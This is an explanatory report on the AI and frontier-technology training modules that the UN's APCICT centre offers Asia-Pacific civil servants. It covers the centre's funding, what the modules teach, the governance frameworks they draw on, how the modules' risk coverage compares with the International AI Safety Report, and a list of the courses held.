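# UN-APCICT's artificial intelligence and frontier technology courses for civil servants

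## APCICT and how it trains government officials

The Asian and Pacific Training Centre for Information and Communication Technology for Development (APCICT) is a United Nations centre in Incheon, Republic of Korea. It teaches government officials in Asia and the Pacific to use information and communication technology (ICT) for economic and social development. Since 2022 it has published training modules on artificial intelligence (AI) for the same officials.

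APCICT is one of several regional institutes of the Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), the UN body in which the region's governments discuss development and agree on joint programmes. ESCAP's members range in size from Tuvalu to China and include a few states from outside the region, such as France and the United States. ESCAP's other institutes deal with statistics, farm machinery, technology transfer and disaster information. APCICT opened on 16 June 2006 to help ESCAP's members and associate members develop the skills and institutions they need to use ICT for socio-economic development. It provides training, shares knowledge and holds meetings between governments and other interested parties, but does not regulate technology.

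APCICT presents most of the technologies it teaches, including AI, as ways to reach the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). These 17 goals, which UN member states set in 2015 for 2030, cover subjects such as poverty, health, education and climate change.

At the end of 2019 the Centre had three main programmes: one for policymakers and civil servants, one for women entrepreneurs, and one for students and young people. The AI modules belong to the programme for officials, the Academy of ICT Essentials for Government Leaders (the Academy), which APCICT launched in 2008.

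### Direction and funding

A Governing Council of nine states oversees the Centre. According to APCICT, the statute has the Republic of Korea nominate one representative as host, while ESCAP elects the other eight members for three-year terms, after which they may stand again. APCICT lists the elected members for 2025 to 2028 as Bangladesh, Cambodia, India, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the Russian Federation, Thailand and Uzbekistan. All except Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan also had seats in 2019.

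The Council meets about once a year. APCICT's *Annotated provisional agenda* (2026) for the September 2026 session in Bangkok lists the usual business: a paper on the Centre's finances and administration, another on its activities since the previous session, and a workplan for the following year. Members comment on each and adopt a report, which then goes to ESCAP's full membership. The Commission endorsed the report of the 2024 session in April 2025, in a one-sentence decision. Recent sessions have lasted one day, which leaves little time to go through a syllabus. The Council can ask for a module on a subject, and has done so, but the Centre's staff and the experts they engage presumably decide the detail of what officials learn.

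Korea provides nearly all of APCICT's funding. ESCAP's *Report of the Governing Council of the Asian and Pacific Training Centre* (2020) includes accounts of the cash received in 2018 and 2019, and ESCAP's *Annual Report* (2025) gives what governments had pledged to the Centre for 2025 by the end of April that year.

| Contributor (US dollars) | Received 2018 | Received 2019 | Pledged for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
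| Republic of Korea | 1,607,557 | 1,573,729 | 1,489,259 |
| India | 20,000 | 19,960 | 20,000 |
| Thailand | 15,000 | – | – |
| Bangladesh | 10,000 | 10,000 | – |
| Macao, China | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cambodia | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,659,557 | 1,610,689 | 1,516,259 |

Korea gave about 97 per cent of total contributions in 2018 and about 98 per cent in 2019, and it made about 98 per cent of the pledges for 2025. In 2019, the city of Incheon gave $800,000 of Korea's contribution and the national Ministry of Science and ICT gave the rest, including about $85,000 for separate projects. Excluding those projects, Korea contributed $1,488,317 in 2019, which is within a thousand dollars of its pledge for 2025. Six years of inflation have therefore reduced what the money buys, and the Centre added most of its AI teaching during the same period.

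Reliance on the host is common among ESCAP's institutes. Japan pledged $1.84 million to the statistical institute it hosts for the year from April 2025, far more than any other contributor. This reliance still leaves APCICT exposed to the budget decisions of one city and one ministry. At the 2019 session, Korea's own representative encouraged the Centre to look for other donors, and the Council recommended that it raise money for the subjects of its modules rather than for the institution itself. The 2025 pledges came from the same few governments as before, although AI would seem an easy subject to raise money for.

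The Centre was in no immediate financial difficulty when those discussions took place. In 2019 it spent $1.31 million, about $396,000 less than its income, and ended the year with a balance of $3.82 million, enough for nearly three years' spending at that rate. It had earmarked the balance for future activities. ESCAP still planned to evaluate APCICT in 2025, under a resolution that calls for a review of each institute's "continued substantive relevance and financial viability". The Centre was to pay for this evaluation from its own voluntary funds. The Council had received an earlier independent evaluation in November 2020.

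Cash also covers only part of the cost of the training. National partners supply rooms, materials and staff, which are not given a value in the accounts. The Council heard in 2019 that these in-kind contributions had made it much easier to teach the programmes in member countries.

### From manuscript to classroom

The Academy's curriculum is divided into modules. Each module contains teaching material on one subject, which APCICT publishes as a document and instructors can use in a classroom or online. Outside specialists are heavily involved in writing the modules. According to APCICT's *Academy* web page, the Centre developed the curriculum with ICT experts from around the world.

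APCICT introduces a finished module to governments at a regional launch, and national training follows. For example, it launched its module on data-driven governance, which is not specifically about AI, in December 2018. ESCAP recorded that by November 2019, Bhutan, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and the Philippines had held workshops for policymakers and training-of-trainers sessions for instructors, who then teach the module to other officials. With spending of $1.3 million a year, APCICT could not reach the civil services of a whole continent in any other way. But it gives up some control, because the quality of a course then depends on people it does not employ.

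Those people work for ICT ministries, civil service organisations and universities, which often translate the material as well. Cambodia's representative told the Council in 2019 that the modules would have to be in Khmer to reach the country's civil servants effectively. Russia offered to support a Russian version, and Indonesia offered to translate the newest modules into its national language. APCICT uses "localization" to mean both translating a module and adapting it to national and subregional circumstances. How much a partner adapts a module will depend on its money and staff.

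Anyone can download the modules free of charge. APCICT issues them under the Creative Commons Attribution 3.0 licence, which lets others copy, translate and alter them if they credit the source. A ministry can therefore build its own course from a module without asking permission. The licence also does not require the ministry to tell APCICT, so use of the modules is hard to count. The Centre recognised this problem, and its plans for 2020 included better monitoring and evaluation, along with guidelines on how national partners should report their use of the programmes.

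APCICT also offers online courses and briefing notes, which reach officials who never attend a workshop. The courses are on the APCICT Virtual Academy, hosted on ESCAP's e-learning platform. Briefing notes are short publications that condense a module for policymakers. Not every module has both, and the delay between a module and its other formats varies. APCICT issued its briefing note on frontier technologies eleven weeks after the modules, while the online version of its AI ethics module came out a year and seven months after the text's publication date.

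APCICT gives two different figures for the number of modules in the Academy. Its January 2026 catalogue lists 21 modules in six categories: introductory, digital connectivity, digital government and transformation, digital inclusion, emerging ICTs, and "transboundary" subjects such as disasters and climate change. Three of the 21 are submodules of a larger one. The *Academy* web page gives the total as 12 modules in 13 languages, above a list of 21 titles. The lower figure appears to date from an earlier stage of the programme, though it might mean that only 12 modules have been translated. Either way, it is a poor guide to how many of the AI modules officials can read in a language other than English.

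The two sets of 21 modules also differ by one title. The web list has a module on data privacy where the catalogue has one on trustworthy AI, so together they hold 22 titles.

APCICT lists 40 countries "throughout the Asia-Pacific region" where it says it has rolled out the Academy. One of them, Trinidad and Tobago, is in the Caribbean, but the other 39 span the region from Armenia to Niue. ESCAP's sister commissions have also introduced the Academy in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. However, "rolled out" could mean anything from a single workshop to a permanent place in a national training college, and the figure covers the whole Academy, most of which is unrelated to AI.

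### The AI modules by date

Governments raised the idea of AI training before APCICT offered any. At the Council session in November 2019, one representative asked the Centre to consider modules on artificial intelligence, blockchain and automation, because new technologies had forced the representative's country to retrain its workforce. Another expected AI and other emerging technologies to increase demand for the Centre's courses, and suggested that a new training agenda could help it raise funds. The priorities in the 2020 workplan were instead data privacy and the needs of vulnerable groups, and the Council heard that limited resources forced the Centre to choose among subjects.

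The first modules written in response to the request appeared 33 months later under the heading "frontier ICTs", APCICT's term for newer information and communication technologies. In practice, the term covers AI, blockchain and the Internet of Things. Blockchain is a way of keeping records in which many computers hold the same copy, so that no single party can quietly change an entry. The Internet of Things is the network of sensors, meters and other devices that collect data and send it over the internet. APCICT wrote an overview module and a submodule on each technology, and left room to add more.

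APCICT's *Knowledge Products* list dates the overview and the submodules on blockchain and the Internet of Things to 26 August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI submodule belongs to the same set, so the Centre's first AI teaching material came out before most officials could try a capable chatbot. *The Ethics of AI* followed, with a publication date of 1 January 2023, though this may indicate only the year. APCICT (2024) announced the online course on 5 August 2024.

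Dates for the later modules are less exact. Neither the catalogue nor the *Academy* web page gives one for *AI Governance for Policymakers and Civil Servants*, but the module covers the UN system's 2024 white paper on AI governance, so its present form can hardly be older than that. *Digital Government for Public Sector Innovation*, a broader module with a part on AI, and *Trustworthy AI for Senior Executives and Project Managers* were both in the catalogue by January 2026, and 2025 is the most likely year for each.

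| Module | Publication | Other formats |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier ICTs for Sustainable Development for Digital Leaders* (overview and three submodules) | 26 August 2022 | Briefing note, 10 November 2022 |
| *The Ethics of AI* | 1 January 2023 | Briefing note, 17 July 2023; online course, 5 August 2024 |
| *AI Governance for Policymakers and Civil Servants* | No date given; 2024 or 2025 | – |
| *Digital Government for Public Sector Innovation* | By January 2026; probably 2025 | – |
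| *Trustworthy AI for Senior Executives and Project Managers* | By January 2026; probably 2025 | – |

"Trustworthy AI", in the last of these titles, means AI that meets stated standards of safety, fairness, transparency, accountability and respect for people's rights. These standards differ somewhat between organisations, so whether a system counts as trustworthy depends partly on which standards an official applies. "Responsible AI" is a related term for the practice of building and using such systems.

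Six of the 21 modules in APCICT's January 2026 catalogue, where submodules are counted separately, have AI as their subject or as a named part of it. The two most recent titles are also aimed at more specific audiences than the early ones were. The frontier ICTs modules were for "digital leaders" in general, whereas *Trustworthy AI* has one set of courses for senior executives, who decide on strategy and oversight, and another for the project managers who put systems into service.

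## What the published AI modules teach

APCICT's first AI module, in 2022, presented AI as a tool for development. The second dealt with ethics, and the modules that followed in 2025 mostly train officials to manage the risks of AI inside an organisation. This account is based on catalogue entries, module web pages and course programmes, which give aims, topics and intended outcomes but not the text that officials read. They show fairly well what each module covers, but are a poor guide to its accuracy or depth.

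These descriptions do not name the modules' authors. The experts who presented each module at its launch may have written it, but APCICT does not confirm this.

### AI as a route to development

*Frontier ICTs for Sustainable Development for Digital Leaders* is for policymakers, managers and officers who work on ICT in the public sector. Suk Kyoung Kim and Rashad Aliyev of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology presented it in September 2022. APCICT says the module's main purpose is to help national leaders "properly apply" frontier ICTs in achieving the SDGs.

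The AI submodule follows the same plan for one technology. According to ESCAP's *Frontier ICTs for Sustainable Development for Digital Leaders*, it defines AI, explains its role in the SDGs, and discusses the barriers and risks of introducing it. It then covers national AI policies, public-sector examples from around the world, and recommendations for policy and international cooperation. APCICT expects the material to help governments that want to adopt AI or write a national strategy. The overview module takes its case studies from the Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, a collection run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries.

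APCICT's argument for teaching these technologies to developing countries was "leapfrogging". A country with little older ICT has less to replace, so it can adopt newer and more efficient technology without repeating every stage that richer countries went through. APCICT's *Regional Launch of the Capacity Building Programme on Frontier ICTs* (2022) describes the low maturity of existing systems as a possible "advantage", provided that governments adopt suitable policies and strategies.

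Some countries have leapfrogged in connectivity, skipping stages to reach an advanced level quickly. *Frontier Technologies to Protect the Environment and Tackle Climate Change*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites a 2017 study of one such country, Azerbaijan. Leapfrogging is harder with AI because AI depends on the reliable networks, digital records and trained staff that a country would like to skip. APCICT (2025) lists limited infrastructure, digital skills gaps and institutional challenges among the region's barriers to digital transformation. The outlines of the later AI modules do not use the word "leapfrogging".

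### Ethics and developing countries

*The Ethics of AI* is for government leaders and policymakers in developing countries. Its catalogue entry opens with the benefits of AI, including lower costs for companies and progress on the SDGs, then describes ethical problems that stop governments from taking full advantage of it. APCICT thus presents ethics partly as a means to adopting AI. It also gives the module the more ambitious aim of a new ethical framework that includes all members of society and allows "peaceful coexistence with AI in the future".

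The module has four topics: trustworthy AI, AI in the information society, the ethics of an "intelligent" information society, and the main ethical challenges in developing countries. According to APCICT, officials who finish it should appreciate the importance of human rights, know the main ethical guidelines, and be better able to set standards for developers, suppliers, users and governments. They should also be able to identify social, economic and cultural conditions that could make AI's problems worse in their own country. The outline gives no examples, but these conditions might include a lack of training data in local languages or weak courts for citizens to appeal to.

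Much of the approach comes from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. When APCICT announced the online course, it described ethics as a "dynamic basis" for assessing AI throughout its life cycle and listed areas of life that AI affects, from employment and healthcare to the media and security. The phrase and much of the list closely follow the opening of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Officials therefore get an account of AI ethics that almost every government has formally accepted, but it is very general, and the module's outline gives little sign of the procedures they would need to apply it.

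### Governance, audit and management

The next module, *AI Governance for Policymakers and Civil Servants*, which APCICT dates to 10 March 2025, begins with machine learning, deep learning and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). It then covers data quality, AI's economic and environmental effects, its uses in public services, international frameworks, risk management and auditing. The module is meant to give participants practical skills to "implement and audit" a governance framework.

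APCICT based the module's briefing note on the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, a quality management method in which an organisation plans a process, carries it out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. Officials first learn the basics, then design a governance framework, test it through an audit, and refine it. When APCICT (2024) presented the module to its national partners, the four sessions covered basic concepts, the effects of AI, governance frameworks, and law and risk management, with no separate session on auditing.

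Timothy Tay Huey En, a Singapore-based consultant, taught those sessions and later the ones on trustworthy AI. Tay is a certified auditor for the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) management standards and has developed courses on cybersecurity, business continuity and AI governance. His background may partly explain the turn towards management systems, although governments and companies elsewhere were making the same shift.

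*Trustworthy AI for Senior Executives and Project Managers* has the longest outline of the AI modules, with 19 topics. The first six are for executives and the other 13 are for project managers. APCICT's *Training on Artificial Intelligence for Directors and Digital Specialists* (2025) describes the material most fully. It is the programme of a course in Manila whose sessions follow the module's topics almost one for one.

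Executives learn about generative AI, agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) and "physical AI", such as robots. The outlines group these under "Industry 5.0", a label for an economy in which people work closely with intelligent machines. Executives then study UNESCO's principles, their organisation's readiness, staffing, change management, and how to measure an AI project's success. A case study presents Singapore's national strategy and AI Verify, its toolkit for testing AI systems.

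The project managers' track is more practical. Participants take an AI system, list the human rights it could affect, and propose a safeguard for each. This rights-based approach judges a system by its effects on people's rights. The outlines combine it with a risk-based approach, in which controls become stricter as the possible harm grows. The two can lead to different decisions, because someone managing risks will usually look for another control where someone assessing rights may reject the system, however useful it is.

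The next topic is impact assessment, in which a team works out whom a system could affect, what harm it could do and how to prevent that harm before the system goes into service. Participants apply Microsoft's method first to credit scoring and then to a system that handles applications for public financial assistance. An algorithmic audit checks whether a system already in use is still fair, accurate and explainable. Managers also write a "model card", a short public document that records what an AI model is for, how well it performs and where it fails.

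Another session covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents in a chosen collection and bases its answer on them. The case study is Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held responsible in 2024 after its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a refund. The session then covers how agentic AI works, how it compares with retrieval, and how to introduce it "in a trustworthy manner". The outline does not list specific controls for agents, such as limiting which databases they can open or requiring a person to approve certain actions.

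The final exercise is about procurement, which suits officials because they buy most of their AI. Its four groups work on data collection, model development, deployment and monitoring, so the exercise seems to be about building an AI system to help with purchasing. That takes different skills from writing a contract for AI or judging a supplier's bid. The only advice on buying AI elsewhere in the Manila programme is a suggestion that agencies might add ethical criteria to their procurement guidelines.

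The exercise also uses Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for its own products. Google's model cards and a training method from the AI developer Anthropic are further case studies. Companies have produced many of the most usable tools in this field, and the course is better for including them. But some of these companies sell AI to governments, and officials who learn to assess AI with a supplier's method may overlook questions the supplier had no reason to include, such as how to change supplier later.

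### AI in the digital government module

*Digital Government for Public Sector Innovation* covers AI in two of its eight topics, one on AI and public sector innovation and the other on global collaboration on AI governance. M. Jae Moon, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul and a consultant to APCICT, presented the module in November 2025. The AI session covered uses of AI for social good, public participation in decisions about AI, and the need to include more countries in AI governance. An earlier session dealt with unequal AI skills as a new kind of digital divide.

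APCICT's *Capacity Building Programme on Digital Government and Cybersecurity for Public Sector Innovation* (2026), the programme of a course in the Philippines, again emphasises opportunity. It has a session on AI as a "driver" of digital transformation, whose listed subjects are administrative efficiency, decisions based on data, and more personalised public services. The opening briefing for senior officials also covers challenges, but the description of the AI session includes no risks.

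The modules' focus has shifted only partly from development through ethics to risk management. APCICT listed no modules on AI or data governance in an earlier edition of its catalogue. It has since added four, on AI governance, trustworthy AI, data governance and digital government. The older modules remain in the catalogue, so an official could still take *Frontier ICTs* alone and learn about AI mainly as a route to the SDGs.

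The SDGs have remained the usual justification throughout, and the Manila course maps UNESCO's principles onto them. "Trustworthy AI" was the first topic of the ethics module before it became the title of a later one. Its meaning has narrowed from what a society should expect of AI to what an organisation should do about it. Every module assumes that governments will adopt AI. An impact assessment can end in a decision to reject a system, but no outline has a topic on when to reject one or how to withdraw one already in use.

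### The frameworks behind the modules

Most of the governance material comes from international frameworks. APCICT's *AI Essential for Policymakers and Civil Servants* (2026), the plan for a course in Yerevan, names all seven frameworks in the table below. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and ASEAN is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

| Framework | What a government or organisation should do | Legal force |
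|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024) | Develop national rules for safe AI; help poorer countries gain access; stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Not binding; covers non-military AI only |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Assess ethical impacts; protect personal data; keep people responsible for decisions; avoid AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | Not binding, though member states report on what they have done |
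| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Invest in research and skills; adopt policies that support trustworthy AI; cooperate with other countries | Not binding; a political commitment by governments that adhere to them |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Ban certain uses; supervise high-risk systems; enforce duties on developers of general-purpose models | Binding in the EU, and on outside firms that sell AI there or whose systems produce output for use there |
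| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Govern, map, measure and manage the risks of each AI system | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Set an AI policy; assign responsibilities; assess risks and impacts; audit the results and correct faults | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) | Set up internal oversight; decide how far people take part in AI-assisted decisions; manage operations; communicate with those affected | Voluntary |

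The EU AI Act is the only law among them, and it does not govern how a ministry in Manila or Yerevan uses AI at home. Officials there can study it as a possible model for national legislation, and local companies that export AI to Europe must comply with it. UNESCO's text was not meant to be binding. According to UNESCO's *Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the General Conference asked in 2019 for an instrument "in the form of a recommendation".

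The Yerevan plan puts the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, the ASEAN guide and Microsoft's standard in one item on "multi-layer" governance. The first is a law, the next two are voluntary guidance, and the last is a company's own rules. An instructor can easily explain these differences, but without that explanation officials could misunderstand their obligations.

The Manila programme gives the number of UNESCO principles as seven, but the Recommendation has ten. The list that ASEAN (2024) adopted and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines both have seven, so the material may have mixed its sources. The programme also describes ISO/IEC 42001 as an audit standard, but it is a standard for management systems. A certificate shows that an organisation has procedures for managing AI, not that any particular AI system is safe or fair.

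A wider objection to the choice of frameworks comes from Vijayakumar, who argues in a discussion paper for an Indian policy institute that AI ethics mostly reflects the values and power structures of the Global North, and that these values are not necessarily universal. The OECD, EU and NIST texts fit this description, as do the company standards. The UN and UNESCO texts fit it less well, since governments from every region negotiated and adopted them. Of the seven, only the ASEAN guide comes from Asia. ASEAN (2025) has since drawn on the guide's recommendations for a Responsible AI Roadmap that runs to 2030. The outlines include no equivalent for officials from the Pacific islands, South Asia and Central Asia from their own subregions.

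### Which risks the modules cover

The modules can be measured against the second International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts published in February 2026. Governments commissioned the report to summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI, and it sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole.

| Risk in the International AI Safety Report | Place in APCICT's outlines |
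|---|---|
| Fake content and other criminal use | Not named; could come under "generative AI risks" |
| Influence and manipulation | Not named; the ethics course covers media and access to information |
| Cyberattacks | Not named; one item on "AI in Cybersecurity" in the Yerevan plan |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not named |
| Unreliable systems | Covered: validation, audit, limits of retrieval |
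| Loss of control | Not named; nearest topics are agentic AI and "novel risks" |
| Effects on jobs | Covered in general terms |
| Loss of human autonomy | Partly covered, through human rights and AI's effects on decisions and social interaction |

The outlines are strongest on subjects that this edition of the safety report does not treat as separate categories. Most of the AI modules cover bias, and a repeated example is Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which marked down women's applications. The outlines also cover opaque decisions, personal data and violations of rights. The safety report's first edition, in January 2025, had sections on bias and privacy, but the second concentrates on newer risks from the most capable systems. A civil servant about to install software that ranks job applicants or benefit claims needs to learn about bias first.

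A topic's absence from an outline is only weak evidence that the module omits it. Loss of control could come up under the heading "Emergence of Novel Risks", or in the case study on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. The Manila programme also includes Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which could easily lead to a discussion of whether machines will obey people. Some of the frameworks address the severe risks directly. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI covers the risk of AI helping people with chemical and biological weapons, and the code of practice under the EU AI Act covers such weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An instructor who taught these documents in full would cover all of these subjects. The outlines do show that APCICT did not think any of them needed its own heading.

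That choice is defensible because most of these officials buy or use AI, and few of their countries have companies that train the most powerful models. They can stop a biased welfare system but have no way to inspect a developer's laboratory. *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants*, a course APCICT held in January 2026 at the request of the Philippine Senate, included practice in writing prompts for participants' daily work. The theory of how an AI system might escape human control would be a strange priority for people who can spare only two or three days.

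This defence is weaker for the people APCICT says it wants to reach. The Yerevan course was for decision makers who "must govern AI, rather than build or operate" it, and the ethics module is supposed to help officials set standards for developers. Legislators and senior policymakers also decide what their country supports in international negotiations, where developers' conduct is a central subject. They need at least an outline of the severe risks, even if they will never test a model.

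A government can face some of these risks even if it does not develop AI. An agent that can open records and run code may do something its users did not intend, and the ministry that installed it will be responsible. *What is Responsible AI?*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, describes a framework that identifies risks by what an agent can do, such as search the internet, execute code or access government databases, and sets out technical controls for each. This material is practical for buyers and would suit APCICT's session on agentic AI.

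Cyberattacks are the clearest gap, because attackers can use AI even against a ministry that doesn't use it. In July 2026, the Philippine course on digital government spent two full days on information security. The eight sessions covered threats, national policy, privacy and running a national response team, but none of their descriptions mentions attackers who use AI. The session on "evolving threats" may well have covered them. The only cybersecurity item in the Yerevan plan is listed among topics on staffing and partnerships, so it could just as easily be about using AI for defence.

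Biological misuse is further from most officials' work. Health and emergency agencies would have to deal with the consequences, but a digital ministry can do little to prevent it, so a short briefing would probably be enough for most participants.

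## Where the courses ran and what is known of their results

Since September 2022, APCICT has announced at least 17 courses that teach officials about AI. Later accounts or speeches at the event confirm that three took place. For the other 14, the evidence is a notice, an agenda or a concept note, which APCICT publishes before a course to set out its aims, audience and timetable. Most of the 14 very probably went ahead, because a ministry or agency had usually agreed to co-host them, but these documents don't record who came or how much of the timetable the trainer covered.

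### The courses

Two of the early national courses were for future trainers. The Manila course in April 2023 aimed to enlarge the pool of people who could train central and local officials, according to APCICT's *Philippines Training of Trainers on Frontier ICTs and Cybersecurity for Sustainable Development*. APCICT's *Training on Ethics of AI* describes a shorter course of the same kind in Cikarang, Indonesia. The Hanoi course covered the same subjects as the 2022 submodules, as listed in APCICT's *Training on AI, Blockchain and IoT* (2024).

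From October 2024, most courses dealt with governance. The agenda for the Phnom Penh course, APCICT's *Embracing Digital Transformation* (2024), starts with a session in which participants say what they hope to learn, so that the trainer can check the objectives against their answers. Other plans show less sign of being adjusted to participants. The notices for the mid-2025 courses in Manila and Bangkok, APCICT's *Capacity Building Program on Data and AI Governance for Philippine Government Officials* and *Executive Training Program on AI Governance for Policy Makers and Civil Servants*, state their aims in nearly the same words.

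The best-documented course ran in Manila in October 2025. Manila Bulletin's *DAP holds AI training for career execs as ordered by PBBM* (2025) reported on it two days after it ended. The second confirmed event was a webinar for the Economic Cooperation Organization (ECO), whose ten members include Türkiye, Iran, Pakistan and the Central Asian states. ECO (2026) published its own account. The third was in Laos. In *Remarks at Capacity Building Programme on AI Governance*, the UN's resident coordinator, Bakhodir Burkhanov, thanked its organisers, the Lao technology ministry, APCICT and Thailand's Digital Economy Promotion Agency (DEPA). ESCAP's *Submissions from entities in the United Nations system* records a workshop for women entrepreneurs in Vientiane in September 2025 with the same partners, so the AI course may date from about then.

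| Date | Place and subject | Partner | Audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 September 2022 | Incheon and online: frontier ICTs, with teachers from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) | Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | ICT policymakers, managers and officers | Announced by APCICT |
| 11–14 April 2023 | Manila: frontier ICTs and cybersecurity | Development Academy of the Philippines (DAP) | Future trainers | Announced by APCICT |
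| 30–31 May 2024 | Hanoi: AI, blockchain and the Internet of Things | A Vietnamese ministry body | Not known | Announced by APCICT |
| 26–27 September 2024 | Cikarang: ethics of AI | Indonesia's communications ministry | Future trainers | Announced by APCICT |
| 30–31 October 2024 | Phnom Penh: AI governance | Cambodia's telecommunications ministry and digital technology academy | Leaders of the Digital Government Committee | Announced by APCICT |
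| 13–14 November 2024 | Incheon: AI and data governance | Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT; Incheon city | APCICT's national partners | Announced by APCICT |
| 3–6 June 2025 | Manila: data and AI governance | Philippine ICT department | Philippine officials | Announced by APCICT |
| 18 July 2025 | Bangkok: AI governance | DEPA | Policymakers and civil servants | Announced by APCICT |
| 1–3 October 2025 | Manila: trustworthy AI | DAP | Directors and digital specialists | Held, according to Manila Bulletin |
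| 5–6 November 2025 | Incheon: trustworthy AI and digital government | Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT; Incheon city and its tourism organisation | APCICT's national partners and other policymakers | Announced by APCICT |
| 13–15 January 2026 | Manila: trustworthy AI and prompt writing | Philippine Senate, which requested it | Policymakers, civil servants and AI practitioners | Announced by APCICT |
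| 17 March 2026 | Online: AI governance | ECO | Officials of ECO states | Held, according to ECO |
| 29–30 April 2026, first planned for 26–27 March | Yerevan: AI governance | Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry | Policymakers and senior officials | Announced by APCICT |
| 24–25 June 2026 | Tashkent: digital government, with a part on AI | Uzbekistan's Ministry of Digital Technologies | Mid-level and senior officials | Announced by APCICT |
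| 7–8 July 2026 | Ashgabat: AI governance | None named | Senior policymakers | Announced by APCICT |
| July 2026 | Philippines: digital government and cybersecurity, with a session on AI | Not known | Philippine officials | Announced by APCICT |
| Not known, perhaps 2025 | Laos: AI governance | Lao technology ministry; DEPA | Senior officials | Held, according to Burkhanov |

The number of courses rose from one a year in 2022 and 2023 to four a year in 2024 and 2025, and to six in the first seven months of 2026. The only AI event since then appears to be a side event on smart cities in Bangkok on 3 September 2026. APCICT's *CICTSTI 5 Side Event* describes it as a place to discuss examples and policy, so it was not a course.

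Five of the 13 national courses were in the Philippines. None was in South Asia or a Pacific island state, although officials from both could attend the regional programmes in Incheon. Nearly all the notices since 2024 are marked "by invitation only", and the hosts presumably chose whom to invite. Selecting participants makes sense for a course aimed at people with particular jobs, but those who attended may not be typical of their civil service.

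In Manila, President Marcos had ordered DAP, the government's main training body, to teach AI to career executives. Directors and specialists from 18 agencies completed the October course, which Timothy Tay taught. A Manila Bulletin article, which reads much like a DAP announcement, said they "are now better equipped" to lead digital change but cited no test or later work as evidence.

The ECO webinar is a rare case where both the plan and an account of the event are available. APCICT had said that participants would review tools for assessing national readiness and identify "practical governance deliverables". According to ECO, Tay gave an overview of international frameworks, member states briefly described their own policies, and everyone discussed future cooperation. ECO lists no deliverables, and speeches from several governments would have left little time to produce them. The webinar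 seems to have met its more modest aims of introducing global trends and frameworks.

### The Ashgabat timetable

APCICT planned the Ashgabat course for senior officials in Turkmenistan, where the government was preparing a national AI strategy for 2026 to 2028. The plan for Yerevan in March 2026 had the same trainer, Tay, and almost identical outlines for the first four sessions. Comparing the two plans shows how far APCICT adapted its standard course. The table uses the times in APCICT's Ashgabat plan and its original Yerevan plan, and leaves out breaks, welcomes and closing sessions.

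| Part of the course | Yerevan (minutes) | Ashgabat (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1: AI technologies and the rights-based approach | 75 | 75 |
| Exercise: risks to human rights | 30 | 60 |
| Session 2: governance frameworks | 90 | 90 |
| Session 3: managing AI in practice | 105 | 105 |
| Session 4: readiness assessment | 90 | 90 |
| Exercise: assess an organisation's readiness | 75 | 135 |
| Session 5: building an AI organisation | 90 | 90 |
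| Exercise: a roadmap for each agency | – | 75 |
| Total | 555 | 720 |

The five taught sessions take 450 minutes in both plans. All of the extra time in Ashgabat went to exercises, which grew from 105 minutes to 270. The actual exercise time may be slightly lower, because the plan for the second day gives lunch an hour but leaves only 30 minutes before the next session. Adding exercises was sensible, since officials can read about frameworks at home but rarely meet colleagues from other agencies in person.

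Readiness takes up 225 of the 720 minutes, more than any other subject. The method is UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a questionnaire that shows how well prepared a country is to follow UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics. It has five dimensions:

- legal and regulatory, such as laws on data protection, public procurement and access to information;
- social and cultural, such as public trust, equality, and the use of minority languages;
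- economic, such as investment in AI and its effects on jobs;
- scientific and educational, such as research, university courses and training;
- technological and infrastructural, such as internet access, computing power and the quality of official statistics.

UNESCO designed the RAM for whole countries. In Egypt, it led to a national readiness report, and UNESCO ran a three-part course for civil servants in connection with the report's launch, according to AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO Trains Egyptian Civil Servants in Responsible AI Governance* (2026). In Ashgabat, small groups were to assess a single agency in a little over two hours. Some of the RAM's questions are easy to apply to an agency. A group assessing a pensions agency could ask whether its records are digital, whether any of its staff can check a supplier's model, and whether a pensioner can appeal against an automated decision.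 Others, such as how many AI researchers the country has, are of little use in assessing an agency.

Groups have no time to collect data, so they rely on what their members already know. This makes the exercise more like a structured discussion than a measurement, and two groups could reach quite different results for the same agency. Its practical value depends on what the groups do next. In the October 2025 course in Manila, APCICT had groups compare their findings, agree on two actions, such as setting up an ethics committee, and present the most important to everyone else. The Ashgabat plan goes further and gives each agency 75 minutes to develop a roadmap, but it does not specify what a roadmap should contain or who would approve it.

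APCICT has varied the length of its RAM sessions and what participants assess. In Manila, executives had an hour for both the explanation and the exercise, and applied the RAM to their own organisations. In Incheon in November 2025, participants had 75 minutes, including a guest talk, and assessed a single use of AI instead. The longer sessions in Yerevan and Ashgabat are an improvement, because an hour is barely enough to explain five dimensions.

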